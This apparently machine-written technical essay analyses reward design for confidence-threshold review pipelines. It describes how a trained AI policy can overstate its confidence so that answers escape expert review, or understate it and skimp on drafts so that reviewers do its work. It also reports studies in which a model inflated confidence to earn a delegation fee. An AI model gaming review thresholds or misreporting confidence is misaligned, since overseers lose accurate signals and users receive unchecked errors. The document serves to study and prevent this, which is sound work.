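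In a review pipeline, the expert's correction often serves as the right answer, which makes the expert right by definition (a = 1). Without a charge, the Mozannar-Sontag surrogate then puts half the probability on deferral and leaves at most half for any one answer, so the model never gains by answering. With a charge of 0.15, the rule becomes Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.85. The correct threshold is 0.80 because the expert is wrong 5% of the time, but those errors don't appear in the data.

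Unreviewed answers are a bigger problem, because deferral losses, like proper scores, need the outcome of every answer. If the trainer assigns zero loss to unchecked answers, the total loss is lowest when no answer is sent for review. The method for choosing experts and extra information handles some missing data by giving more weight to observations that were less likely to be made. However, it assumes that every record has a label and that the probability of each observation is known and above zero. Answers with a stated confidence above the review threshold have no chance of getting a label, so weighting can't correct for the missing labels unless experts also check some of these answers.

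## Overstating confidence to avoid review

Suppose that the policy earns a fixed extra reward D whenever an answer escapes review, whether the answer is right or wrong. The trainer still grades every draft and charges a Brier penalty of weight w. If the true chance p is below the review threshold t, an honest report sends the answer to the expert. To escape, the policy has to report at least t. The penalty grows with the distance from p, so the best report that escapes is t itself. Reporting t instead of p adds w(t − p)² to the expected penalty and gains D. Overstating therefore pays when

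D > w(t − p)²,

which holds for every p between t − √(D/w) and t.

With D = 0.01, w = 1 and t = 0.8, the square root is 0.1, so the policy reports 0.8 for every answer with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.8.

| True chance p | Extra penalty for reporting 0.8 | Net gain from overstating | Best report | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | −0.0125 | 0.65 | expert |
| 0.72 | 0.0064 | +0.0036 | 0.80 | stands |
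| 0.79 | 0.0001 | +0.0099 | 0.80 | stands |

Even a stake of D = 0.01, one hundredth of the usual reward for a right answer, matters. If 900 answers have true chances of being right spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.95, honest reports send 600 of them to the expert. With this stake, only 400 go, and the other 200 skip review with an average chance of 0.75 of being right. About 50 of those are wrong, compared with about 10 if the expert from the running example had answered them.

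### Why a heavier penalty doesn't remove it

Increasing the weight w narrows the range of overstated answers, but halving the range requires quadrupling w. At w = 4 the policy overstates confidences between 0.75 and 0.8, and at w = 100 it overstates those between 0.79 and 0.8.

No finite weight w eliminates the range of true chances just below t where overstating is worthwhile. The policy receives all of D as soon as its report reaches t, while the penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the misreport. For an answer with a true chance of 0.799, reporting 0.8 adds only 0.000001w to the expected penalty, so w would have to be 10,000 to cancel a gain of 0.01. Even at that weight, an answer with a true chance of 0.7999 would still be worth overstating.

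Switching to another strictly proper score doesn't solve the problem either, because under every such score the expected loss from reporting t shrinks to zero as p approaches t. The logarithmic score with weight 1 only narrows the range to between about 0.74 and 0.8. Very heavy penalties also bring back the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, unless the reward for right answers grows with them.

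### Where the stake comes from

A developer can create D unintentionally. If an agent's reward counts finished tasks, and a task held up for expert review counts late or not at all, every review lowers the reward. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a commercial version in which an agent earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, even if the agent then fails.

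A penalty for needing correction has the same effect. Robot training uses such penalties deliberately. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human starts to intervene. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps just before a human takes over, the last one most heavily. It counts only the first few takeovers in each run, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the reward for the task.

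In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, which avoids interventions but never completes the landing. If the supervisor stepped in at every departure from the best action, avoiding interventions would mean doing the task properly. A review threshold on stated confidence is a much weaker guide, because the policy can avoid review by raising its stated confidence without changing its answer.

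The stake D depends on what the trainer penalises. If every review is penalised, D is the same for every answer. If only corrections are penalised, the penalty applies only when the draft was wrong, which has probability 1 − p, so D is largest for the answers least likely to be right. With a penalty of 0.05 per correction, D is 0.010 when p is 0.8 and 0.015 when p is 0.7. Overstating then gains more than it loses when p is about 0.67 or higher.

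Raters who like confident answers are a less visible source of overstated confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the policy's reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, to varying degrees. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar pattern in wording. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that stress certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters did not prefer emphatic wording, but they marked down hedging.

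It is unclear how much this contributes to today's overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. It suggests that RLHF may add to the gap but didn't test this, and it attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of its questions. A reward for sounding confident also differs from a fixed D because it can keep increasing as stated confidence rises above the threshold t, which can push reports well past t.

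### The inflation formula

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a general version of this problem. An agent chooses an action, knows its chance p of succeeding, and reports a confidence r. An approval rule q gives the probability q(r) that the agent may go ahead without a human. The agent's payoff is

w_C · S(r, p) + w_A · q(r) · R,

where S is the expected value of a strictly proper score, R is the reward for the action if it goes ahead, and w_C and w_A are the weights on accuracy and on acting alone. If q jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold t and S is the Brier score, this is the problem above with w = w_C and D = w_A · R.

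Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, trace this conflict to Craig Boutilier's 2011 analysis of experts who receive a proper score for a forecast but also have a stake in the decision it leads to.

An approval rule can also rise smoothly, so that a higher report makes review less likely without ruling it out. Under the Brier score, the best report is where the slopes of the two terms cancel, which gives 2w_C(r − p) = w_A · R · q′(r). When the stake is small compared with the penalty, the solution is approximately

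r = p + (w_A · R / 2w_C) · q′(p),

where q′(p) is the slope of the approval rule at p. The overstatement is largest where the rule is steepest.

For example, an S-shaped (logistic) rule might let 27% of answers skip review at a report of 0.7, half at 0.8 and 73% at 0.9. With the same stake of 0.01 and a weight of 1, the policy overstates its confidence by about 0.002 at p = 0.5, 0.010 at 0.7, 0.012 at 0.8 and 0.007 at 0.95. These misreports are much smaller than the hard threshold's, which reached 0.1 and all fell just below 0.8, but they occur over the whole scale, including for answers that should skip review.

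For other proper scores, replace the 2 in the formula with the curvature of the score's convex function at p. The overstatement under the logarithmic score is therefore about a third as large as under the Brier score at p = 0.8, and about a tenth as large at 0.95. The formula fails if the stake is large and the review rule rises steeply further up the scale, because the best report can then jump to that steep rise.

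Every smooth approval rule that depends on the reported confidence gives people a reason to misreport some beliefs. The expected value of a proper score has zero slope where the report r equals the true belief p, so honesty can be best for every p only if the approval probability q also has zero slope everywhere, meaning that it doesn't depend on the report. Lovén and Tarkoma note that when approval has a fixed positive value, understating confidence can't be advantageous under a rule where approval never becomes less likely as reported confidence rises.

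### How many graded answers it takes to notice

This kind of overstatement takes a long time to detect from outcomes. Lovén and colleagues consider an overseer who compares a stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. The number of graded answers she needs to detect a gap of Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². By their bound, about 6/Δ² answers are enough to keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the gap each below 5%.

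In the example, if the overstated answers are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8, they are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The bound requires about 2,400 graded answers from this group. A standard approximation gives about 750, but under either calculation, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. These answers escaped review, so nobody has graded them in the normal course of work. Reports that pile up at 1 are easier to catch because a single wrong answer stated at 100% refutes the claim. The number of graded answers needed is then proportional to 1/Δ.

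A cluster of reports at exactly 0.8 could be an earlier warning, and the trainer can look for it without grading any answers. The Australian forecasters who lowered thunderstorm probabilities to just under 30% produced a similar cluster. But language models tend to report round numbers anyway, so a cluster at 0.8 is convincing evidence only if the cluster moves too when the trainer changes the threshold, say to 0.77, and trains again.

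### Helpful, calibrated and fully autonomous

Lovén and colleagues are best known for a broader claim about three goals. Helpfulness is the average task reward of the agent's chosen actions. Calibration is the agent's average expected score, which is highest when every report equals p. Autonomy is the average probability of approval. They prove that no policy can maximize all three at once if the best action's chance of success falls below the threshold on some share μ of tasks.

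Maximum helpfulness requires taking the best action on every task. Maximum calibration requires reporting that action's true chance of being correct, which is below the threshold on a share μ of tasks. Those reports don't pass a hard threshold, so autonomy is at most 1 − μ. In the running example, if the four kinds of answer are equally common, an honest policy that gives its best answers has an autonomy of at most 0.5.

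Under a hard threshold, a policy can meet any two of the goals. It can give its best answers and report its confidence honestly, accepting review of the doubtful ones. It can give its best answers and overstate its confidence to avoid review. Or it can report honestly and avoid review by giving safer answers, if they exist. For example, a policy that is 60% sure a battle took place in 1763 could say "in the eighteenth century" with an honest confidence of 0.95. This answer avoids review but is less useful.

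The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and has little to do with incentives. The proof doesn't use the reward for acting alone, so the conclusion holds even for an agent that gains nothing by escaping review. In effect, the theorem shows that honest reports send some answers to an expert whenever some answers are doubtful. A review pipeline is meant to do that, so its lack of full autonomy isn't a fault. Lovén and colleagues themselves describe the result as a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure.

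The theorem also requires calibration per answer. Lovén and colleagues point out that the impossibility disappears if calibration on average is enough. For example, the policy that reported 0.86 for every answer was calibrated on average and avoided review entirely. A developer who checks only calibration on average could find that a policy meets all three goals even though its reports are useless for choosing what to review.

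### Choosing the best of 32 answers

To test the inflation result, Lovén and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a chosen formula. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in programming. The researchers kept the answer with the highest value of

−w_C(r − y)² + w_A · [r ≥ t],

where y is again the outcome, and the bracket is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold. They used six values of N from 1 to 32, six ratios w_A/w_C from 0 to 4, three thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and five random seeds, which makes 540 configurations. They called a task binding if the model's accuracy on it, measured in separate runs, was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, 72 of the 100 tasks were binding.

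All five of their predictions held:

- With N = 32, raising the ratio from 0 to 4 increased the average Brier penalty by 0.113, or 41%.
- Overstatement on binding tasks rose with the ratio and then levelled off.
- At a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers on binding tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection.
- Overstatement at that threshold was 59 times as large on binding tasks as on the others.
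- With no bonus for reaching the threshold, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the Brier penalty by half.

The researchers then ran all 540 configurations on Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five predictions held again. The rise with the ratio was the weakest result on both models, though still significant.

The standardised effect sizes ranged from 1.10 to 5.35, and Lovén and colleagues warn that the upper end is too high. The 5.35 comes from comparing binding tasks with the others, which treats every selected answer as a separate observation instead of averaging by task. In a control where they picked answers at random, the other signs of inflated confidence vanished, but this effect size rose to 6.47. The model is already overconfident on hard tasks, so the difference between hard and easy tasks isn't evidence that the threshold bonus had any effect.

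The evidence for a steady rise also rests on fewer distinct settings than the five ratios tested. The Brier penalty can't exceed w_C. Once w_A is at least as large as w_C, any answer that reaches the threshold scores higher than any answer that doesn't, so ratios of 1, 2 and 4 must select the same answers. The reported rank correlation between ratio and overstatement is 0.89 over the five levels, which is the value that results if overstatement rises up to a ratio of 1 and then stays constant.

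The clustering just above the threshold also depends partly on the formula. If all the candidates that reach the threshold are wrong, the formula picks the one with the lowest confidence. The researchers also tried a selection method that favours higher confidence among answers above the threshold. With this method, the clustering reversed at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 because the selected reports moved towards the top of the scale. Raters who prefer confident answers could have a similar effect.

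The larger limitation is that the researchers didn't train a model in this experiment. They also calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, rather than using its stated confidence, because in an earlier version the stated confidence was 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest. The results confirm that a threshold bonus can outweigh a Brier penalty over the range of confidence values a real model produces. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training would lead a model to state higher confidence.

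### A fee for every delegated task

Arghal and colleagues tested reports that a language model chose itself, again without training it. They told the model its true chance of success on each task and had it report high or low confidence to a simulated user. The model earned a fee if the user delegated the task, whether or not it then succeeded. It faced no Brier penalty, but a failure could damage its reputation with the user and lose it the next fee.

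The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail and on 98% of those it was likely to complete. Its own payoff estimates explain the overstatement, since it chose the report with the higher estimated payoff 95% of the time when the two differed. Poor self-knowledge can't explain it, because the model knew its true chances of success. The model overstated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's estimates implied only a 68% chance that she would.

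In a second test, the model estimated its chance of being right on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When the researchers only asked for its confidence, it was right 72.6% of the time and stated an average confidence of 82.2%. When the fee applied, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 0.096 to 0.192, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%, so a review threshold of 0.9 would have let through about twice the proportion of errors.

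### What the inflation result needs

The derivation assumes that the trainer grades every answer, including those that escape review; otherwise nothing limits the overstatement.

It also assumes that training reaches the best report. With a hard threshold for review, honesty is a local optimum. If an answer has a 0.75 chance of being correct, raising the report to 0.76 only adds to the penalty, and the gain from avoiding review appears at 0.8. A policy that never reports 0.8 or higher on such answers won't learn to overstate its confidence.

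Lovén and colleagues prove that training with the Brier score pushes an honest policy's reports upwards at any positive stake if they scatter around p in a bell-shaped curve, because some of them land above the threshold. The proof allows reports below 0 and above 1, which are impossible in practice. In another of their examples, where reports scatter around 0.2 but are cut off at 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.7, training can push the reports down even when overstating would earn more. This probably does little to protect language models from learning to overstate, because they state high confidence so often that they will try reports above the threshold early in training.

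The most important premise for designing a reward is that escaping review earns the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In the payoff of Lovén and colleagues, an approved action earns R, and a failure lowers the payoff only through the accuracy score. Making the gain depend on correctness isn't enough to prevent overstatement. If unreviewed right answers earn 1 and all other answers earn 0, D equals p, and with w = 1 the policy reports 0.8 for every answer whose true chance of being right is between about 0.28 and 0.8. Unreviewed errors have to lose enough that D is zero or negative just below the threshold.

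Suppose that an unreviewed right answer earns b, an unreviewed wrong one loses L, and a reviewed answer earns nothing. The stake in review is then

D = pb − (1 − p)L,

which is zero at p = L/(b + L). Setting this break-even point equal to t gives L = b · t/(1 − t), the same odds as in the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for guessing. With b = 0.01 and t = 0.8, the loss is 0.04. The table gives the net gain from reporting 0.8 instead of p, including a Brier penalty of weight 1.

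| True chance p | Unreviewed errors also earn 0.01 | They lose 0.02 | They lose 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.0125 | −0.0230 | −0.0300 |
| 0.72 | +0.0036 | −0.0048 | −0.0104 |
| 0.79 | +0.0099 | +0.0036 | −0.0006 |

With a loss of 0.04, any positive weight on the Brier penalty makes the true chance the only best report. The stake still changes sign at the threshold, but it passes through zero there instead of jumping, so the policy gains nothing by overstating its confidence to move a slightly doubtful answer above the threshold.

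The loss has to be the right size, and to apply it, the trainer has to find errors among answers that no expert reviewed. With a loss of 0.02, the break-even point is 0.67, and the policy overstates its confidence in answers between 0.75 and 0.8. With a loss of 0.08, the break-even point is 0.89, and the policy understates its confidence instead. For answers between 0.8 and about 0.855, it gets more reward by reporting just under 0.8 and letting the expert take over.

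## Understating confidence to hand work to reviewers

A reward scheme can also favour review. In the simplest case, the trainer rewards the final answer, whoever wrote it, and deducts nothing for the expert's time. In the running example, the expert's version is right 95% of the time, so a reviewed answer earns 0.95 on average and an unreviewed one earns p. The stake in review, D = p − 0.95, is negative whenever the model's answer is less likely to be right than the expert's.

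Suppose the trainer grades every draft and subtracts a Brier penalty of weight 1. If p is 0.8 or higher, an honest report lets the answer stand. To get a review, the policy has to report just under 0.8, which adds (p − 0.8)² to the expected penalty and gains 0.95 − p. Understating therefore pays when

0.95 − p > (p − 0.8)²,

which holds for every p between 0.8 and about 0.93.

| True chance p | Gain from review | Extra penalty for reporting just under 0.8 | Net gain from understating |
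|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.0000 | +0.1500 |
| 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.0025 | +0.0975 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.0100 | +0.0400 |
| 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |

As with overstatement, a heavier penalty narrows the range but can't eliminate it. At a weight of 100, the policy still understates its confidence when its actual confidence is as high as about 0.83.

In the overstatement example, honest reports send 600 of the 900 evenly spread answers to the expert, and this policy sends about 865. The extra 265 reviews prevent about 22 errors, but if a review costs 15% as much as a wrong answer, those reviews cost as much as 40 errors. The final answers still become more accurate, so a developer who measures only their accuracy would see an improvement.

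### What a review charge does

A charge for each review lowers what a reviewed answer earns. At 0.15, the break-even charge under the deferral losses, a reviewed answer earns 0.80 and honest reports are optimal. Other charges distort the reports in one direction or the other:

| Charge per review | A reviewed answer earns | Answers the policy misreports | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.93 | understated |
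| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.89 | understated |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | none | |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.80 | overstated |

If a developer noticed too many reviews and raised the charge from 0.05 to 0.25, the workload would fall, but the policy would start overstating its confidence in doubtful answers, which would keep them from reaching the expert.

### Three uses of a correction

Whether a correction rewards the act of flagging an answer depends on how the trainer uses it.

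If the reward for the whole episode is based on the corrected answer, the model is rewarded for flagging its answer for review. Standard reinforcement learning makes every part of a high-scoring response more likely, including the low confidence that sent the answer to the expert.

The policy can also be trained to imitate the expert's corrections. This doesn't reward flagging, but it can still distort confidence. Suppose the policy gave a wrong draft a confidence of 0.5 and the expert corrected it. If the training example pairs the corrected answer with the old 0.5, the policy learns to state 0.5 for answers that are right 95% of the time. Leaving the confidence out of the example avoids this.

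Finally, the expert's correction can be used to label the first draft right or wrong. The reward then depends on the draft and its stated confidence, and the policy gets no credit for the expert's work. Under RLCR, though, the policy still gains by flagging drafts if ungraded drafts get no reward.

### Less effort on drafts that an expert will fix

So far the draft's quality has been fixed, but a policy can also learn to put less work into it. Trainers often subtract a small penalty for long responses, which reduces the reward for careful reasoning. Suppose a quick draft has a 0.60 chance of being right, while a careful one has a 0.85 chance but loses 0.03 to the length penalty. This example omits the Brier penalty for simplicity. Without review, the careful draft earns 0.82 and the quick one 0.60. If the expert reviews both and review carries no penalty, the careful draft earns 0.92 and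 the quick one 0.95.

The break-even charge only partly restores the reason for effort. With a charge of 0.15, the quick draft earns 0.80 after review, and the careful draft earns 0.82 without it. But if careful work raised the chance of a correct answer only to 0.75, both drafts would go to the expert. The careful draft would then earn 0.77 and the quick one 0.80, because extra effort earns nothing if the answer still falls below the review threshold.

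This also affects what the policy learns. If the expert corrects every response to a question, good and bad drafts get about the same reward, so training doesn't favour the good ones. The policy could stop improving on the questions it hands over, which are usually the ones where it has most to learn. Training it to imitate the corrections would still teach it those answers.

Economists have studied the same problem with human analysts. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, a preliminary paper, models an analyst whose hidden effort makes a first report more likely to be right, after which reviewers revise it. Let S be the chance that a right first report leads to a right final one, and R the chance that a wrong first report does. If effort raises the first report's accuracy by Δ, it raises the final report's accuracy by only

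Δ(S − R).

In the running example, S and R are both 0.95, so effort has no effect on the final answer's accuracy.

Ye also considers paying the analyst whenever the final report agrees with the first one. Effort then raises the chance of payment by Δ(S + R − 1). The next table gives the share of Δ that reaches the reward under each scheme, for three kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | S | R | Reward a right final answer | Reward agreement | Grade the first draft |
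|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate after any draft | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Better at confirming than repairing | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When both schemes reward effort, rewarding agreement gives at least as strong an incentive as rewarding final accuracy if and only if reviewers correct at least half of the wrong reports. Grading the first report directly is better than either scheme.

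The model assumes that effort affects later events only through the first report. Ye notes that if the confidence score varied with effort, it would have to be modelled separately. The formulas therefore cover only drafts already being sent to an expert, not the policy's choice of whether to send them.

### What models do when they can ask for help

There is little direct evidence that training teaches a model to offload work by understating its confidence. In the closest experiments, the model can ask for help directly, without a confidence threshold deciding when it gets help.

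Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics and coding problems with at most one question to a larger model. They warn that rewarding only the final answer can encourage too many calls, but they give this as their reason for using a more complicated reward, not as a measurement of offloading.

Their method first has the small model try each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds at most 12 times, the trainer labels the problem as needing help. The trainer then rewards the model for calling for help on those problems and for not calling on the others. In the last stage of training, the trainer applies this reward plus 0.2 times the reward for a right final answer to the words before the call, and only the final-answer reward to the words after it. The decision to call therefore gets much less credit for success after the call.

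Training made the model more selective about when it called for help. Before training, it called less often on harder mathematics problems (a rank correlation of −0.32 between difficulty and calls). After the first stage, the correlation was +0.75, and the model called for help on 20% of problems in an easier test and 85% in a competition-level one. The last stage cut calls by 35–40% on fairly easy mathematics problems but by only about 3% on the hardest, with overall accuracy almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier system, SWE-Protégé, whose training penalises any attempt that never consults the expert, which in effect rewards asking.

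A second experiment shows something closer to reduced effort. In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for its final answers to mathematics problems and let it consult three copies of a larger model. Early in training, the model consulted them often and wrote noticeably shorter responses than one trained without experts. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model delegating parts of its reasoning. Later in training, it consulted them much less often and its responses became longer.

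However, the researchers were withdrawing the help at the same time. At training step s, an expert's reply reached the model with probability 1/s, so by step 100 a call almost never got a reply through. The decline in calls is therefore poor evidence that a model with permanent free help would learn to do without it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) offers a smaller hint. It describes a coding agent that, after reinforcement learning, tended to run unit tests before trying any code, without explicitly weighing the relative costs. This observation comes from comparing example transcripts, and the checks were automatic.

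Models can ask for help too often without any such training. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and consulting the expert carried a stated waiting penalty. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert could score at most −0.5, while one that answered alone could score no lower than 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

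Telling the models about a penalty for consulting hardly deterred them. When the waiting penalty rose from 0 to 0.1 points, the best policy would have consulted 10 to 16 percentage points less often, but four of the seven models consulted 12 to 14 percentage points more often. The models did consult more when their confidence was lower, so they had a usable signal of doubt but did not weigh it properly against the penalty. Fine-tuning on the task cut the points lost through bad decisions by 59–87% on new questions, but it also made the models less consistent across conditions where consulting had the same expected score. The penalty therefore has to be part of the reward during training, and even then a model may learn the particular conditions it saw better than the general rule.

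### HiL-Bench and a reward for good questions

Other tests find that models ask for help too rarely. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Each task has three to five of these problems, called blockers, which the agent discovers as it works. The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing information only if the question targets a blocker. Models almost never pass a task without this help.

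The benchmark scores the questions with two measures. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

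On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per task on average and resolved 14% of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions and resolved 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Of ten models, GPT-5.5 had the highest Ask-F1 over both kinds of task, with precision and recall both 53%. It completed 29% of the tasks within three attempts. When four of the models received all the missing information at the start, they completed 75–89%.

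Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had resolved. They trained separate models on 120 tasks of each kind and tested them on 30 others. Precision, recall and the share of completed tasks all rose, although the reward did not include task completion. Training on database tasks also improved questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The test sets are small, but this transfer suggests that the models learned more than habits specific to one kind of task.

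This reward penalizes wasted questions less than Ask-F1 does. In a task with four blockers, a question that resolves a new one adds 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of resolving a new blocker is above about 15%. A developer whose experts are expensive would need a larger penalty.

HiL-Bench also tests a different skill from the one a model needs when low confidence sends its answer to expert review. The missing information exists only in the simulated person's records, so asking for it never spares the agent work it could do itself. Every task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether a trained model has learned not to ask an expert when it needs no help.

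### Grading drafts, charging for reviews and capping them

Under the reward with a Brier penalty, a policy whose answer has a 0.85 chance of being right can report 0.85 honestly, report 0.79 to get a review, or replace the draft with nonsense and report 0. The table gives the expected reward for each option. In the last row, the trainer grades every draft under RLCR and gives no credit for corrections.

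| Reward scheme | Honest, 0.85 | Understated, 0.79 | Nonsense, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, free review | 0.723 | 0.819 | 0.950 |
| Final answer, charge of 0.15 | 0.723 | 0.669 | 0.800 |
| Draft graded before correction | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.000 |

With no penalty for review, submitting nonsense gets a higher reward than understating confidence, because it avoids the Brier penalty. A review penalty makes honesty score better than understating for a given draft, but nonsense still gets the highest reward. Grading the draft before reviewers correct it removes both incentives and fully rewards effort. The policy then gains nothing by seeking or avoiding review, which is harmless because the threshold decides whether an answer goes to review.

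Grades are hard to get. Even below the threshold, where the expert sees the drafts, an edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. An expert who rewrites clumsy but correct answers would teach the policy that they were errors, unless she grades the drafts separately from her edits. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this by measuring how often the model succeeds alone, but it needs many attempts at questions with known answers. Its labels also don't reflect whether the advisor can do better.

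A penalty per review is simpler, since the trainer only has to count reviews. But a single penalty, like a single threshold, fails when the expert's accuracy varies. For example, if the expert is right 99% of the time on a topic, a penalty of 0.15 is too low, and the policy understates its confidence in answers with up to about a 0.84 chance of being right. The penalty would have to vary by topic, so the trainer would have to estimate the expert's accuracy on each one.

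A fixed budget limits the workload whatever the policy reports, but it can't adapt to how many answers need review. With a cap of 400 reviews for the 900 answers above, 200 answers that deserve review would miss out even if the reports were honest. The timing of the help can matter as much as the total. Song and colleagues compared their shrinking access with a fixed 2% chance of receiving each reply, chosen to give the same total help. When they later tested the models without experts, average scores on three sets of competition problems were 64.1 after training with shrinking access, 59.7 with the fixed rate, and 59.2 with no experts. Shrinking access suits a model that will eventually work alone, but a review pipeline keeps its expert after training. If the policy still gets credit for the expert's corrections, it still has an incentive to understate its confidence under a cap, and answers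 must compete for the limited reviews.

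## Scoring confidence when only reviewed answers are checked

The calculations so far mostly assumed the trainer grades every draft, but a review pipeline normally has grades only for drafts with confidence below the threshold. Suppose the trainer applies the Brier score to reviewed drafts and gives unreviewed drafts zero, and that review affects the policy's reward in no other way.

If the score is a penalty, unreviewed answers avoid it, so the policy does best to report a confidence of at least 0.8 for every doubtful answer. Any report from 0.8 to 1.0 earns the same score of zero.

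Now suppose the trainer gives the same score as a bonus, equal to 1 minus the squared gap. A draft with honestly reported confidence receives at least 0.75 on average if an expert reviews it and nothing if it isn't reviewed. The policy then reports just under 0.8 for all its good answers, so every draft goes to the expert.

### A constant that decides the direction

When the trainer grades every draft, adding a constant K to every score does not change the best report. When only reviewed drafts are scored, K becomes a reward for being reviewed. The table gives the expected reward for the best report that leads to review, which is the honest one for the first two answers and just under 0.8 for the others. The policy seeks review when the entry is positive and avoids it when the entry is negative.

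| True chance p | K = 0 (penalty) | K = 0.16 | K = 1 (bonus) | Intended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.09 | +0.75 | expert |
| 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.05 | +0.79 | expert |
| 0.85 | −0.13 | +0.03 | +0.87 | stands |
| 0.95 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.93 | stands |

The middle value, 0.16, is the expected penalty for an honest report of 0.8, but it gives the wrong review decision for all four answers. The expected Brier penalty is smaller for answers the policy is surer of, so a fixed reward makes review worthwhile for those answers first. No other constant works either, because K would have to be above 0.25 to send the coin toss to the expert and below 0.07 to avoid sending the answer at 0.95.

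### What the reviewed answers leave out

Statisticians call labels selective when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of bail. If a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended. A model trained on the defendants who were released learns how often they reoffend, which may differ from the rate among all defendants. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when researchers estimate a test's accuracy mainly from patients whose test result led to a definitive examination.

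Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model on 10,000 cases. Its AUROC was 0.84 over all cases, but on the cases with known outcomes it was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a known outcome and 0.91 when easy cases were. Sending low-confidence answers to review also selects hard cases, so grading only the reviewed answers can make a model seem worse than it is at separating right answers from wrong ones.

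By contrast, calibration plots, which compare stated confidence with the share of right answers, stayed accurate when selection depended only on the information the model used. They became misleading when selection depended on the outcome. In a review pipeline, selection depends on the stated confidence, so the plot is accurate below the review threshold and has no data above it.

Checking only reviewed answers can miss overstatement completely. For example, the policy with a stake of 0.01 in avoiding review reported 0.8 for every answer with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.8. The expert saw 400 of its 900 answers, all with honest confidence, so a plot of the reviewed cases would look perfect. The 200 overstated answers would not appear in the plot because none of them were reviewed. Understatement is easier to see because it sends answers to the expert. If a policy reports just under 0.8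 for answers with true chances from 0.8 to 0.93, the expert finds that about 87% of them are right.

A trainer might try to score the unreviewed answers using feedback from users, but whether users respond can depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose 100 answers have a stated confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right. If users report 5 of the 10 errors and confirm 9 of the 90 right answers, the trainer sees 64% accuracy and concludes that a perfectly calibrated model is badly overconfident.

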